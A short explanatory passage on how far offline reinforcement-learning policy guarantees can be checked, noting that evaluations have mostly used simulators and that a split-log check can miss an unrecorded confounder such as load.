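No published study appears to have deployed robust policies on many real systems and counted how often their returns fell below the stated bounds. Petrik and Russell tested their methods in simulated environments, and Thomas and colleagues ran their website test in a simulator built from real records. In discussing how to choose state variables, *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes the general difficulty that offline data provide no ground truth for comparing performance.

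A company can partly check a guarantee by computing a bound for the operator's existing policy from the first half of its log and comparing it with the average return in the second half. A bound well above that average would suggest that the environment is changing or the state isn't Markov. But the check can easily miss an unrecorded load. The operator's choices depend on the load in the same way in both halves, so estimates from the log are accurate for the operator's policy even when they are badly wrong for a policy that always uses A. The company would have to use A in some randomly chosen weeks to detect that error.
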